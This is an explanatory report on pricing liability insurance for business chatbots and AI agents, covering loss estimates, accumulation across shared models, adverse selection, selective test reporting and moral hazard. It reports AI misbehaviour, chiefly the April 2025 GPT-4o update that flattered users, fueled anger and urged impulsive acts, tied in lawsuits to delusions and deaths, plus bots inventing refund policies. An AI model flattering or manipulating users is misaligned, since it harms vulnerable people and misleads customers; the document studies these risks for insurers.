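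The researchers set the dollar figures by rule and checked the scale against 31 public events, but these cover some tasks thinly. The only event for document tasks is the $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. An expert who audited 300 traces left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because the expert saw those labels first. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the results help compare pricing methods and shouldn't serve as final rates.

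They also used 1,000 real coding traces to test when a person should step in. Having a person review 18.8% of the tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes by 72%, to about $3,100, though these losses again came from the rules. Better pricing alone did not change the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss to the insurer.

### What a chatbot's logs would need

The traces in this work mostly show agents using tools, whereas a chatbot does harm through what it says. The default scores give looking something up an irreversibility of zero and sending an outside message 0.8, whatever the message says. A bot that looks up the return policy and misstates it would leave the same pattern of actions as one that quotes it correctly. The rules also discount harm from advice, which is most of what a chatbot produces, because the cause of such harm is harder to prove. In a small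 trial on customer-service tasks, the link between activity and risk could reverse, because an agent that did very little had sometimes failed when a rule stopped it from acting.

To price the risk from a shop's chatbot conversations, an insurer would have to sort the replies by subject, check them against the shop's actual policies and record how much each customer stood to lose, so that a false refund promise on a $4,000 order counts for more than one on a $40 order. It would also want to know what the customer did next. To avoid handing over customers' private messages, the shop could do the sorting itself and send the insurer only totals, but the insurer would have to check a sample.

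The shop's bot suits this approach because its job is narrow. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role because open-ended ones don't produce comparable histories. A companion app is very open-ended. The method also prices each session separately, and the researchers say that risk building up across sessions would need its own calibration. If a user becomes more isolated over eight months, an insurer may not be able to attribute the loss to any one conversation.

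### Revenue and the going rate

Most insurers still price mainly on revenue, which is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a larger company may well attract larger claims. But revenue can completely fail to reflect the exposure. Two shops might each have revenue of $20 million, while one shop's bot has 200,000 conversations a year and the other's has 2 million. If the bots were identical, their ordinary claims would cost about $2,400 and $24,000. A price per conversation would reflect that difference. The insurer could charge a deposit at the start of the year and adjust it once it knew the actual number of conversations.

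Cyber insurance offers some evidence that such measures work. A Gallagher Re study of cyber claims found that the size and complexity of a company's internet presence helped explain claim frequency beyond what revenue, industry and country could. The number of internet addresses visible from outside can track claims more closely than revenue or headcount does, according to Insurance Business's *Leaked data found to be key signal in cyber claims analysis*. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent seems to be the volume of conversations. But cyber insurers could check their measures against real claims, and their evidence concerns how often claims occur, which is easier to estimate than how large they are.

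Published prices for AI liability cover are scarce, and Cowbell's announcement included none. The anonymous website AgentInsured lists the usual starting price for a $5 million limit as $15,000 to $45,000 a year in 2026. This figure is weak evidence, and the site describes it as an emerging market observation.

If the range is roughly right, insurers would have between $9,750 and $29,250 a year left for claims after 35% for expenses and profit. That would pay for one full $5 million loss every 170 to 510 years, with nothing left for smaller claims, so insurers must be assuming that full losses are no more frequent than that. The shop's $27,600 premium with a retention falls within the range, though the shop's figures are invented. For the companion app in the first example, a policy with a $5 million limit that included defense costs would pay either $1 million or $5 million per claim, or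 $2.6 million on average. At one claim a decade, claims alone would average $260,000 a year, nearly six times the top of the range.

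## Allowing for one model failing many policyholders at once

The premiums for the shop and the companion app are based on the assumption that each policyholder's claims are independent of everyone else's. That assumption fails if a thousand shops' bots start making the same mistake in the same week. Insurers call this problem accumulation.

Insurers already deal with many policyholders claiming at once after hurricanes. But a hurricane has a measurable wind speed and a limited path, so an insurer can spread its risk by covering houses in both Florida and Japan. Leung and colleagues point out that a failure in a shared model has no comparable outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity. Shops in Florida and Japan may also rent the same model, so covering both may not spread the risk.

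### How many bots share a model

Three developers receive nearly all the money businesses spend on renting models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November, puts Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, for a total of 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. The report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo has invested in Anthropic.

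Spending is only a rough guide to how many chatbots share a model, since much of it pays for coding. Open-source models had 4% of the spending but 19% of the usage, and a deployer that runs one on its own computers decides when to update it. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a different leader and less concentration. Of 162 companies that named a main platform for building AI agents, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. An insurer can't work out from market figures which models its policyholders share, so it has to record the model for each policy.

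When a developer updates a model, every bot that uses the latest version can change at once. A deployer can often stay on a fixed version for a while, but developers eventually retire old versions, and many deployers then have to switch to a newer one at about the same time.

Trout and colleagues list several shared causes that don't involve an update, including a trick that gets past the safeguards of many models, a bad setting in a widely used application, and a court ruling that widens liability for every deployer at once. Such a ruling would affect even an insurer whose policyholders all used different models.

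### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented change of this kind happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed ChatGPT's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

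OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. An insurer relying on these test results would have had no warning.

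This update is weaker evidence than Trout and colleagues suggest when they cite it to show how a developer's change can spread to every application built on its models. OpenAI described a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and Willison notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of the model. The update changed one company's product for a huge number of users, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that other deployers' bots changed too.

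Nobody has published a figure for the losses it caused, and OpenAI's account reports none. The lawsuits over GPT-4o mostly blame other decisions:

- Seven suits from November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about flattery, according to Fortune (2025).
- A suit over the killing by Stein-Erik Soelberg blames the design that OpenAI introduced in May 2024, as Fortune (2025) also reports.
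- Allan Brooks says that ChatGPT drew him into delusions in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, according to his complaint, published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025).
- A plaintiff named Jacquez says he was already in psychosis that April, when a separate update gave ChatGPT access to all his past conversations, according to Futurism's *Reality Break*.

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails from users since March. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The count covers more than the days of the April update. Flattery seems to have been a lasting trait of the model that the update made worse for a few days. The lasting trait is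 the greater worry for an insurer because it had far longer to cause harm.

### A portfolio with a shared defect

The numbers in this example are invented. An insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the claims are independent, its 1-in-200-year loss, the amount it has a 0.5% chance of exceeding in a year, is about $19 million.

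If there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared defect produces claims from 30% of the policyholders, the expected loss rises only to about $13 million. But a year with the defect costs about $307 million (300 claims from the defect and about seven ordinary ones). Such years come once a century on average, so the 1-in-200-year loss is also about $307 million, sixteen times what it was without the defect.

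Selling more policies doesn't help, as this formula for the average loss per policy shows:

variance of the average loss ≈ σ²/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *g*)²

Here *n* is the number of policies, σ² is the variance of one policy's ordinary losses, and *q* is the yearly chance of the shared defect. The average loss per policy is *b* in a year with the defect and *g* in a year without it. The first term shrinks as the insurer adds policies, but the second, which Xu and colleagues derive for a faulty model update, doesn't contain *n* and so stays the same.

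In the example, *b* is $307,000 and *g* is $10,000. Without the defect, growing from 1,000 policies to 100,000 would cut the standard deviation of the average loss from about $3,150 to $315. With the defect, the standard deviation stays near $29,600, more than twice the expected loss per policy.

The defect raises the price mainly by increasing the capital the insurer needs. Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to cover the gap between its expected loss and its 1-in-200-year loss, the standard that European rules use, and its investors want a 10% return on that money. Without the defect, it needs $9 million of capital and has to charge about $10,900 per policy before expenses. With the defect, its expected loss is 30% higher, but it needs about $294 million of capital and has to charge about $42,400 per policy, almost four times as much.

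This price also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of the defect were 0.4% a year instead of 1%, the 1-in-200-year loss would be about $21 million and the price about $12,200. At 0.6%, they would be about $304 million and $41,000. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out a chance of 0.6% would take 500 years without a shared defect. An insurer can avoid the sudden jump by basing its capital on the average loss in the worst 1% of years. That average is about $135 million at 0.4% and $192 million at 0.6%, so it still depends on a guess about the probability.

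### What limits the loss, and who pays for it

Insurers now control accumulation mostly through exclusions and low policy limits, which Trout and colleagues call blunt but effective. The table shows how several possible responses would affect the invented portfolio, assuming a 1% chance of the defect.

| Response | Insurer's expected loss | Insurer's 1-in-200-year loss | Price per policy before expenses |
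|---|---|---|---|
| None | $13 million | $307 million | $42,400 |
| $100,000 sublimit for shared defects | $10.3 million | $37 million | $12,900 |
| Policies spread evenly over three models | $13 million | $112 million | $22,900 |
| Reinsurance for yearly losses above $50 million | $10.4 million | $50 million | $22,100 |
| Exclusion of shared defects | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |

A sublimit is a lower cap for one kind of loss within a policy. It makes the cover much cheaper, but each deployer affected by the shared defect has to pay $900,000 of its $1 million claim. A small company could go bankrupt, and the injured person might then collect little.

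Capping the exposure to each model leaves the deployer's cover intact. In the third row, which is based on each model having an independent 1% chance of a defect, one defect produces about 100 claims instead of 300. But the insurer loses business. If half of its applicants use one developer's models, it has to turn some away or persuade them to switch. It also has to keep checking which models its policyholders use, because a deployer can change models during the year.

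Reinsurance moves the loss to a company that can bear it more cheaply because it also covers earthquakes and storms. The fourth row uses an assumed price of three times the reinsurer's expected payout, or $7.7 million a year. That might be too little if the reinsurer has sold the same protection to five insurers whose policyholders all rent the same model.

Leung and colleagues also consider catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event occurs. These need a trigger that everyone can observe, such as an outage or the withdrawal of a model, but such a trigger could be badly matched to losses. In the case of GPT-4o, a bond tied to withdrawals could have paid out for the April update, which has no known losses, but not for the original release, which has led to several wrongful-death suits. Leung and colleagues also discuss a government backstop, but expect it to come last,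 since no shared AI failure has yet forced governments to decide on one.

### When many claims count as one

Liability policies often treat related claims as a single claim, which can help or hurt the policyholder. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot misstate a fee to 200 customers, who lose $2,000 each, and the policy has a retention of $25,000 per claim. If these are 200 separate claims, each falls below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one claim for $400,000, the insurer pays $375,000.

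A companion app company facing three death claims of $5 million each would instead want them counted separately. With a limit of $1 million per claim and $3 million for the year, it would receive $3 million if the deaths counted as three claims but only $1 million if they counted as one.

Parties to an insurance contract often disagree about which claims are related. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Courts usually look at whether losses are close in time and place, which doesn't help much when people in fifty countries use the same model. Trout and colleagues suggest that the contract should specify what makes claims related, for instance by stating whether similar false answers caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

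If the factor is the model version, everything a chatbot gets wrong between two updates could become one claim. If it is a specific defect, someone has to show that the same defect caused each reply. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). An insurer could argue that all the suits that blame the early release of GPT-4o come from one decision, while OpenAI could reply that each concerns a different person and months of different conversations.

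The same question comes up between the insurer and its reinsurer. If the reinsurance covered only single events above $50 million, the insurer in the example could collect only if its 300 claims counted as one event.

### Excluding the developer's failures

The exclusion is the cheapest option in the table. Trout and colleagues consider it the most workable approach for now because no single deployer can control a failure in the developer's model. They list outages, systemic defects and hallucinations as examples of losses to exclude.

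Hallucinations don't belong on that list. When a shop's bot invents a refund policy, the words come from the developer's model, so an exclusion for model hallucinations would remove the cover the shop wanted to buy. Most such errors are also unrelated to accumulation, because each involves one bot giving one customer a wrong answer. Elsewhere, Trout and colleagues describe a much narrower exclusion for large-scale outages at a developer, which wouldn't affect the shop's cover.

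An insurer could instead exclude, or preferably sublimit, only defects that produce claims from more than, say, 50 of its policyholders. That would fit the problem better, but a deployer couldn't know when it bought the policy whether a given mistake would be covered, because coverage would depend on how many of the insurer's other customers made claims for the same defect. The insurer might also have to delay payment until it had counted those customers.

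Any exclusion of this kind requires someone to establish where the error began. In the case of the planning firm's wrong answer about retirement money, the model may have made up the rule, or the firm's own document may have been unclear. Only the first would be the developer's failure. To tell them apart, the insurer would need the page the bot retrieved, the bot's instructions at the time and the exact model version. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without such logs the question is often impossible to settle, and that the exclusion then only moves the uncertainty from writing the contract to handling the claim.

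### The case that the problem is small today

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. Most deployments are narrow, and few businesses have AI cover yet. Developers offer several model families that tend to fail in different ways, and they fix faults quickly, so a defect is less likely to cause decades of hidden harm, as asbestos did. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect many systems at once, but none has led to a major loss.

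Trout and colleagues also point out that most companies building applications keep a backup model from another developer. Data from the venture capital firm a16z is consistent with this. In a panel of about 1,000 companies, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so roughly 40% or more must have used both. This is less reassuring about harmful behavior than about outages, because a backup takes over when a model stops responding, and a model that invents refund policies is still responding. A company may also use one developer's models for coding and the other's for customer service, with no backup for either.

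A better argument, at least for shops, is that a developer can reverse a bad update quickly. Suppose 1,000 shops like the one in the earlier example rent the same model, and an update raises its rate of false statements tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%. If the developer reverses the update after five days, each shop's bot makes about 490 extra false statements. At one claim per 1,000 false statements and $6,000 per claim, the update would add about $3 million to the $24 million in claims the insurer already expects from all the shops. If nobody noticed the problem for six months, the extra cost would be about $108 million.

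Shops would probably notice a fault in the model within days, because customers complain when a promised refund doesn't arrive. Users of a companion app may enjoy the flattery that is harming them, as the first users of the GPT-4o update seem to have done. Each resulting claim could cost millions. An insurer could therefore reasonably cover a thousand shops that use one model while strictly limiting how many companion apps it covers on that model.

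## Adverse selection when the insurer cannot tell risks apart

An insurer that limits how many deployers it covers on one model can still lose money if mostly the riskiest deployers buy its policies. A deployer can read its own logs and knows which tests its chatbot failed, while the insurer sees only what the deployer sends. Trout and colleagues therefore expect a high risk of adverse selection in AI insurance by default. They imagine two voice agents that give financial advice and look much the same to an insurer, though only one has robust filters and human oversight.

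They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from different developers' models. The models were similarly capable, but the results varied widely, apparently because of differences in safeguards.

### From used cars to insurance

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains adverse selection using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

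In his numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on sale is then *p*/2, and a buyer will pay only 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. That is less than the price, so nobody sells a car.

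In insurance, the buyer knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. Raising the price didn't help insurers, because the people who still bought were those most certain they would need care. In a 1956 survey of 2,809 families, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. Retirement may explain part of the drop, since most people with medical insurance had it through an employer or another group.

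### Three groups of deployers

This invented market has equal numbers of three kinds of deployer. Each would pay up to 25% more than its own expected loss for full cover. The insurer can't tell them apart, and the prices leave out its expenses.

| Group | Expected loss a year | Most it would pay | At the average price of $40,000 | If a test identifies the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | $10,000 | $12,500 | Leaves | Leaves at $20,000 |
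| Middle | $30,000 | $37,500 | Leaves | Buys, and ends up paying $30,000 |
| Riskiest | $80,000 | $100,000 | Buys | Pays $80,000 |

At a price of $40,000, only the riskiest group buys, so the insurer loses $40,000 on each policy until it raises the price to $80,000. The other two groups go without cover, even though they would pay more than their claims are likely to cost.

A test that identifies only the riskiest group keeps the middle group insured but not the safest. These two groups have an average expected loss of $20,000, which is still more than the safest deployers would pay. Once those deployers leave, the price rises to $30,000, which the middle group accepts. The safest would stay only if there were at least seven of them for every deployer in the middle group.

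The test also has to be fairly accurate. If it missed one in five of the riskiest deployers, those it missed would raise the middle group's price to about $38,300, and the middle group would leave too.

Expenses make this harder. In the earlier example, 35% of the shop's premium went to expenses and profit. At that share, a deployer would have to pay 54% more than its expected loss even if the insurer knew its risk exactly, and nobody in this market would buy.

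Xu and colleagues found large subsidies between customers in their simulated portfolio of AI agents. Under a single flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial deployments underpaid by up to $55,000. An insurer could correct much of this without any testing, because it can easily see which customers run financial operations. It would have more trouble telling apart two banks whose bots differ only in how well they are set up.

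### Letting deployers choose their retention

An insurer can also offer several policies and learn about deployers from which one they choose. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyzes insurers that compete on the price and amount of cover. In its model, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price, while low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low price. High-risk customers avoid the cheaper policy because they would have to bear too much of their own losses.

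No single policy can serve both high-risk and low-risk customers for long, because a competitor can attract the low-risk ones with slightly less cover at a lower price. If the two groups are fairly similar, the market may have no stable outcome.

In the three-group market, safer deployers would lose much of their cover. Full cover is worth $100,000 to a deployer in the riskiest group and costs $80,000, so buying it leaves the deployer $20,000 better off than having no insurance. If a policy's value to a deployer is proportional to the share of each loss it pays, a middle-group policy that pays a share *m* costs $30,000 × *m* but is worth $100,000 × *m* to a deployer in the riskiest group, a gain of $70,000 × *m*. To keep the riskiest group from switching, that gain can't exceed $20,000, so the middle group's policy can pay at most about 29% of each loss.

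The safest group's policy must likewise be unattractive to the middle group, so it can pay only about 8% of each loss, for a premium of roughly $780. Every group now buys something, but the safest group is almost uninsured. If a test first identified the riskiest group, the insurer could offer the middle group full cover and the safest group cover for 27% of each loss. Offering a choice of retentions is therefore much more useful alongside a test than on its own.

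Retentions sort deployers by risk only if the deployers can pay them. A startup with $100,000 in the bank might accept a $2 million retention because a large claim would bankrupt it either way. Rothschild and Stiglitz also assumed that every insurer knows which policies a customer already holds. If insurers don't know this, a risky deployer could buy several cheap partial policies and combine them. Cyber insurers have used more than menus of policies. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, they responded to adverse selection by requiring detailed risk assessments.

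### Disclosure, certificates and compulsory cover

In theory, voluntary disclosure could let the insurer tell all three groups apart. If the safest deployers showed their test results and paid $10,000, the other two groups would face an average price of $55,000. The middle group would then show its results too, and the insurer could assume that anyone who still disclosed nothing belonged to the riskiest group.

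The cost of testing could deter the safest deployers from buying insurance. A deployer in the safest group would pay $10,000 for full cover that is worth $12,500 to it, a gain of only $2,500. Testing the road-safety chatbot took about $5,700 of the tester's time at the rate assumed earlier. At that cost, a deployer in the safest group would do better to skip both the test and the insurance, while one in the middle group, which gains $7,500 from insurance, would still pay for the test.

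A cheaper method is to accept what applicants report and check it only after a claim. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models an applicant's decision whether to exaggerate its security for a lower premium and risk a penalty later. Auditing after claims would work better for a shop with four claims a year than for a companion app with one claim a decade. Even if the insurer audited every claim, the app's penalty would have to be about ten times the yearly saving to make exaggeration unprofitable.

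Certification lets many insurers use the same test, but a pass-or-fail certificate such as AIUC-1 does not distinguish the safest deployers from those that barely passed, so the safest still subsidize the others' premiums. A graded certificate would help more if deployers with better grades actually had fewer or smaller claims.

If cover is compulsory, the safest deployers cannot drop out of the insurance market. Akerlof made this argument for Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people. *Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) similarly found that, in a model with a single insurer, a market could exist if everyone had to buy cover. For AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* outlines a mandate covering many developers and deployers.

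In the three-group market, a mandate would make every deployer pay $40,000. Each of the safest deployers would overpay by $30,000 and each in the middle group by $10,000, and the extra money would go toward the riskiest group's claims. Some of the safest deployers would probably switch off their chatbots rather than pay.

Large customers can have a similar effect by requiring suppliers to carry insurance. A company that sells chatbots to banks may accept an overpriced policy to keep a contract worth far more than the premium. A shop's customers, however, are unlikely to ask whether its bot is insured.

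### Showing only the best test

An applicant may choose which test results to disclose. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many private versions and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

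To measure how much luck this adds, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but a gap between identical copies can't reflect a difference in quality.

An insurer may not know how many tests an applicant ran, but it can calculate how many hidden tests would make the result unconvincing. Yang and Chen (2026) do this for rankings in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* In one of their examples, a model's lead remains convincing with up to 17 hidden versions but not with 27, if the scores of any two versions have a correlation of at least 0.56. Similar versions tend to get similar scores, so choosing the best one gains less from luck.

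If a typical bot averages six false statements in the shop's test of 3,000 conversations, it has only a 1.7% chance of making one or none in a single test. A report of one false statement therefore looks like good evidence of a better bot. But if the applicant ran three independent tests and sent only the best, a typical bot's chance of doing that well would be just over 5%. Selective reporting is less likely to produce a report of no false statements, because a typical bot would need 21 tests to have the same chance of making none in at least one of them.

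Applicants can also choose how to score a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety, found that the scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

Pre-registration can limit these choices. Before the test, the applicant writes down what it will do and how it will interpret the result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing the categories of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. The shop's plan might name 3,000 recent customer questions, a particular grader and the number of false statements that would raise the premium. The shop would also have to agree to send the result, whatever it was.

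*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, gives full credit only if a report states whether the evaluators pre-registered their interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. An insurer could be that third party. Pre-registration is currently "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

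An applicant could still test its bot in private and register a test only when it knew the bot would pass. An insurer can prevent this by running its own test with secret questions. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, and an insurer could similarly require the applicant's evaluator to hand over the results of every test from the past year.

Even when insurers run the tests themselves, an applicant that does badly with one insurer can try another. Applying to five insurers that each run a separate test gives the applicant the same advantage as running five tests itself and reporting only the best result. Insurers could close this loophole by sharing results.

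### When the insurer knows more

All of this depends on deployers knowing their own risk, and many small ones probably don't. A shop that got its chatbot with its website software may never have read the logs. Its yearly claim count is also an unreliable measure of its risk, since a shop that should expect eight claims a year has about a 10% chance of four or fewer.

An insurer that covers 50 shops using the same model sees far more claims than any one shop does, and may well understand the model's weaknesses better. Each shop still knows more about its own setup, such as an outdated returns page. The insurer may also use its better information to turn customers away. Akerlof noted that medical insurers selected healthy people, which left those who most needed insurance least able to get it.

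Deployers differ in caution as well as in risk. A cautious company may test its chatbot thoroughly and buy plenty of insurance, while a reckless one does neither. The buyers are then safer than average, which economists call advantageous selection. Rothschild and Stiglitz left this out by assuming that customers differ in only one respect. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) cite evidence that buyers' private information has several dimensions.

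A change in what deployers would pay can reverse the result in the three-group market. If the safest deployers would pay up to $25,000, and the riskiest only $15,000 because they expect to go bankrupt if anyone sues, the insurer can charge $20,000. The safest and middle groups buy, the riskiest do not, and the insurer covers its expected claims without testing anyone. But people harmed by the riskiest chatbots would be worse off, because they would be suing companies with little money and no insurance.

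### Who buys cover in practice

Evidence from cyber insurance points toward adverse selection but is hard to interpret. In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American public companies, using security ratings from October 2022 to October 2023. The ratings are based on signs such as how promptly a company installs security patches. Companies with cyber insurance often had higher measured risk and were more prone to attack.

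Risky companies may have been more eager to buy insurance, or insured companies may have become careless. Comparing ratings from before and after each company first bought a policy would help separate these explanations, but one year of ratings allows few such comparisons. A third possibility is that companies with more customer data both attract more attacks and have better reasons to insure. The study also covers large public companies, which probably know much more about their own security than a small shop knows about its chatbot.

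*Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) describes research suggesting that companies buy insurance partly because their managers fear the personal consequences of a bad event. It also cites Baker and Griffith (2007), who used demand for corporate liability insurance as a predictor of bad governance. So an underwriter might reasonably ask why a small deployer wants an unusually high limit.

The main evidence on AI cover is the Geneva Association survey mentioned earlier, reported in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The survey polled 600 people involved in their companies' insurance decisions in February 2025, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. All of their organizations used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. More than 90% of respondents wanted cover for generative AI risks.

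Demand for insurance was higher among businesses that used generative AI more often or had experienced severe failures, which Jia and colleagues see as a sign of potential adverse selection. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily raise demand. The pattern held after adjusting for company size, industry and country.

This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it seems. Heavy use is a problem for an insurer only if the insurer can't see it, and charging per conversation would solve much of that problem. An insurer can also ask about past failures, though some applicants will hide them. One of the survey's two measures of demand was whether respondents believed their existing insurance already covered these risks. More than 60% of those at medium-sized and large companies did, and many may be wrong, because many policies don't mention AI.

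The survey also left out businesses that had not recently bought insurance, so it can't show whether the safest deployers are staying away. An insurer could learn more from its own customers. If shops it rated as equally risky chose different limits, and those with higher limits later made more claims, the shops with higher limits may have known something the insurer didn't. They may also have become less careful once they had more cover.

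## Moral hazard and how policy terms can limit it

Moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care, was once an argument against allowing liability insurance at all. Shavell writes in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that people in the early nineteenth century would have considered such insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. Insurers now sell it routinely, partly because they write terms that give policyholders reasons to stay careful. These terms are harder to write for a chatbot, because its behavior changes often and depends partly on another company.

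### A $20,000 safeguard

Suppose a deployer expects $60,000 of claims a year. A safeguard, such as a better filter and someone to review what it flags, would cost $20,000 a year and cut expected claims to $30,000. These numbers are invented and exclude the insurer's expenses.

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the deployer | Does the deployer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | Yes |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | No |
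| Deployer pays half of each loss | $15,000 | No |
| Deployer pays 70% of each loss | $21,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $30,000 | Yes |

The deployer buys the safeguard if it keeps more than two thirds of the losses, which is the safeguard's cost divided by the losses it prevents. It would buy a $3,000 filter that prevented the same losses if it kept more than 10% of them. A small retention therefore gives the deployer a reason to buy only safeguards that are cheap relative to the losses they prevent.

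*On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyzes both insurers that can observe how much care a policyholder takes and insurers that can't. If they can't, policyholders generally do best with partial cover. If the deployer bore 70% of its losses, it would spend $20,000 on the safeguard, $21,000 on its share of the losses and $9,000 on the premium. The total would be $50,000, compared with $60,000 for full cover without the safeguard. But the deployer would again bear most of the risk it wanted to insure, so a cautious one might well choose full cover and skip the safeguard.

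If the insurer can see the safeguard, the deployer also pays $50,000 but bears no risk. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) proved that any additional information about care, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. For a small shop, though, the gain may be less than the cost of collecting the information.

Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) concluded that selling liability insurance is socially desirable even though it changes incentives. The later article adds two conditions that often don't hold for chatbots: the company must be able to pay for the harm it causes, and it must not escape liability. If the $20,000 safeguard also spared customers $200,000 of losses they would never have sued over, even an uninsured deployer would have no financial reason to count those losses. Policy terms can at best restore the incentives that lawsuits would have created.

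### Retentions and limits

Holmstrom's model implies that accident policies should include a deductible when there is moral hazard. If care affects only how often accidents happen, and the insurer is indifferent to risk, the policyholder should pay the same fixed amount toward each accident. A filter that stops false statements about returns roughly fits this case. Transferring a distressed user to a person can also make a loss smaller, which is a reason for the deployer to bear a share of large losses too.

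A fixed retention can work well for small claims but fail for large ones. With a $25,000 retention, the shop in the earlier example would pay about 71% of the cost of its ordinary claims, so it would have good reason to prevent false refund promises. If all its losses were of that kind, the $20,000 safeguard would be worth buying. But the shop would pay just over 1% of a $2 million claim over a car seat, so it would have almost no direct financial reason to prevent the injury.

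According to Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, doctors typically carry almost complete cover, contrary to what the theory predicts. Her explanation is that courts make mistakes about negligence, so even careful doctors want insurance and a legal defense, and an insurer that pays only part of a loss has less reason to fight the claim. Suppose spending $90,000 on lawyers would cut the chance of losing a $1 million case by 15 percentage points. That reduction is worth $150,000 to an insurer that pays the whole loss, but only $50,000 to one that pays a third.

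A retention also gives the deployer a reason to settle small claims without reporting them, so the insurer may not learn about the chatbot's false refund promises until one leads to a lawsuit.

Under a policy limit, the deployer pays any loss above the limit, which should encourage it to prevent the worst outcomes. This doesn't work if the loss would bankrupt the deployer anyway. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 liability by three percentage points, a benefit of $3,000. Someone with only $20,000 to lose would gain $600, less than the precaution costs. A companion-app startup that couldn't cover a $5 million death claim is in the same position. Requiring it to buy more insurance could make it more or less careful, since *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements tend to improve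 care only when insurers can observe it.

### Conditions on safeguards

An insurer can also require the safeguard as a condition of cover, check for it only after a claim, and refuse to pay if it was missing. A deployer that secretly skipped the $20,000 safeguard would lose money on average if the insurer caught the lapse in more than a third of the deployer's claims.

Refusing to pay can be too harsh, however, particularly for an injured person suing a company with no money. Haynes Boone's *5 issues for policyholders pursuing recovery litigation to consider* explains that some state statutes and policies protect a policyholder that made a false statement in its application unless the statement was material or contributed to the loss. If the company promised a filter but didn't use it, the insurer could test whether that mattered by running the harmful conversation through the filter. If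 the filter blocked the reply in 90 of 100 attempts, its absence clearly mattered.

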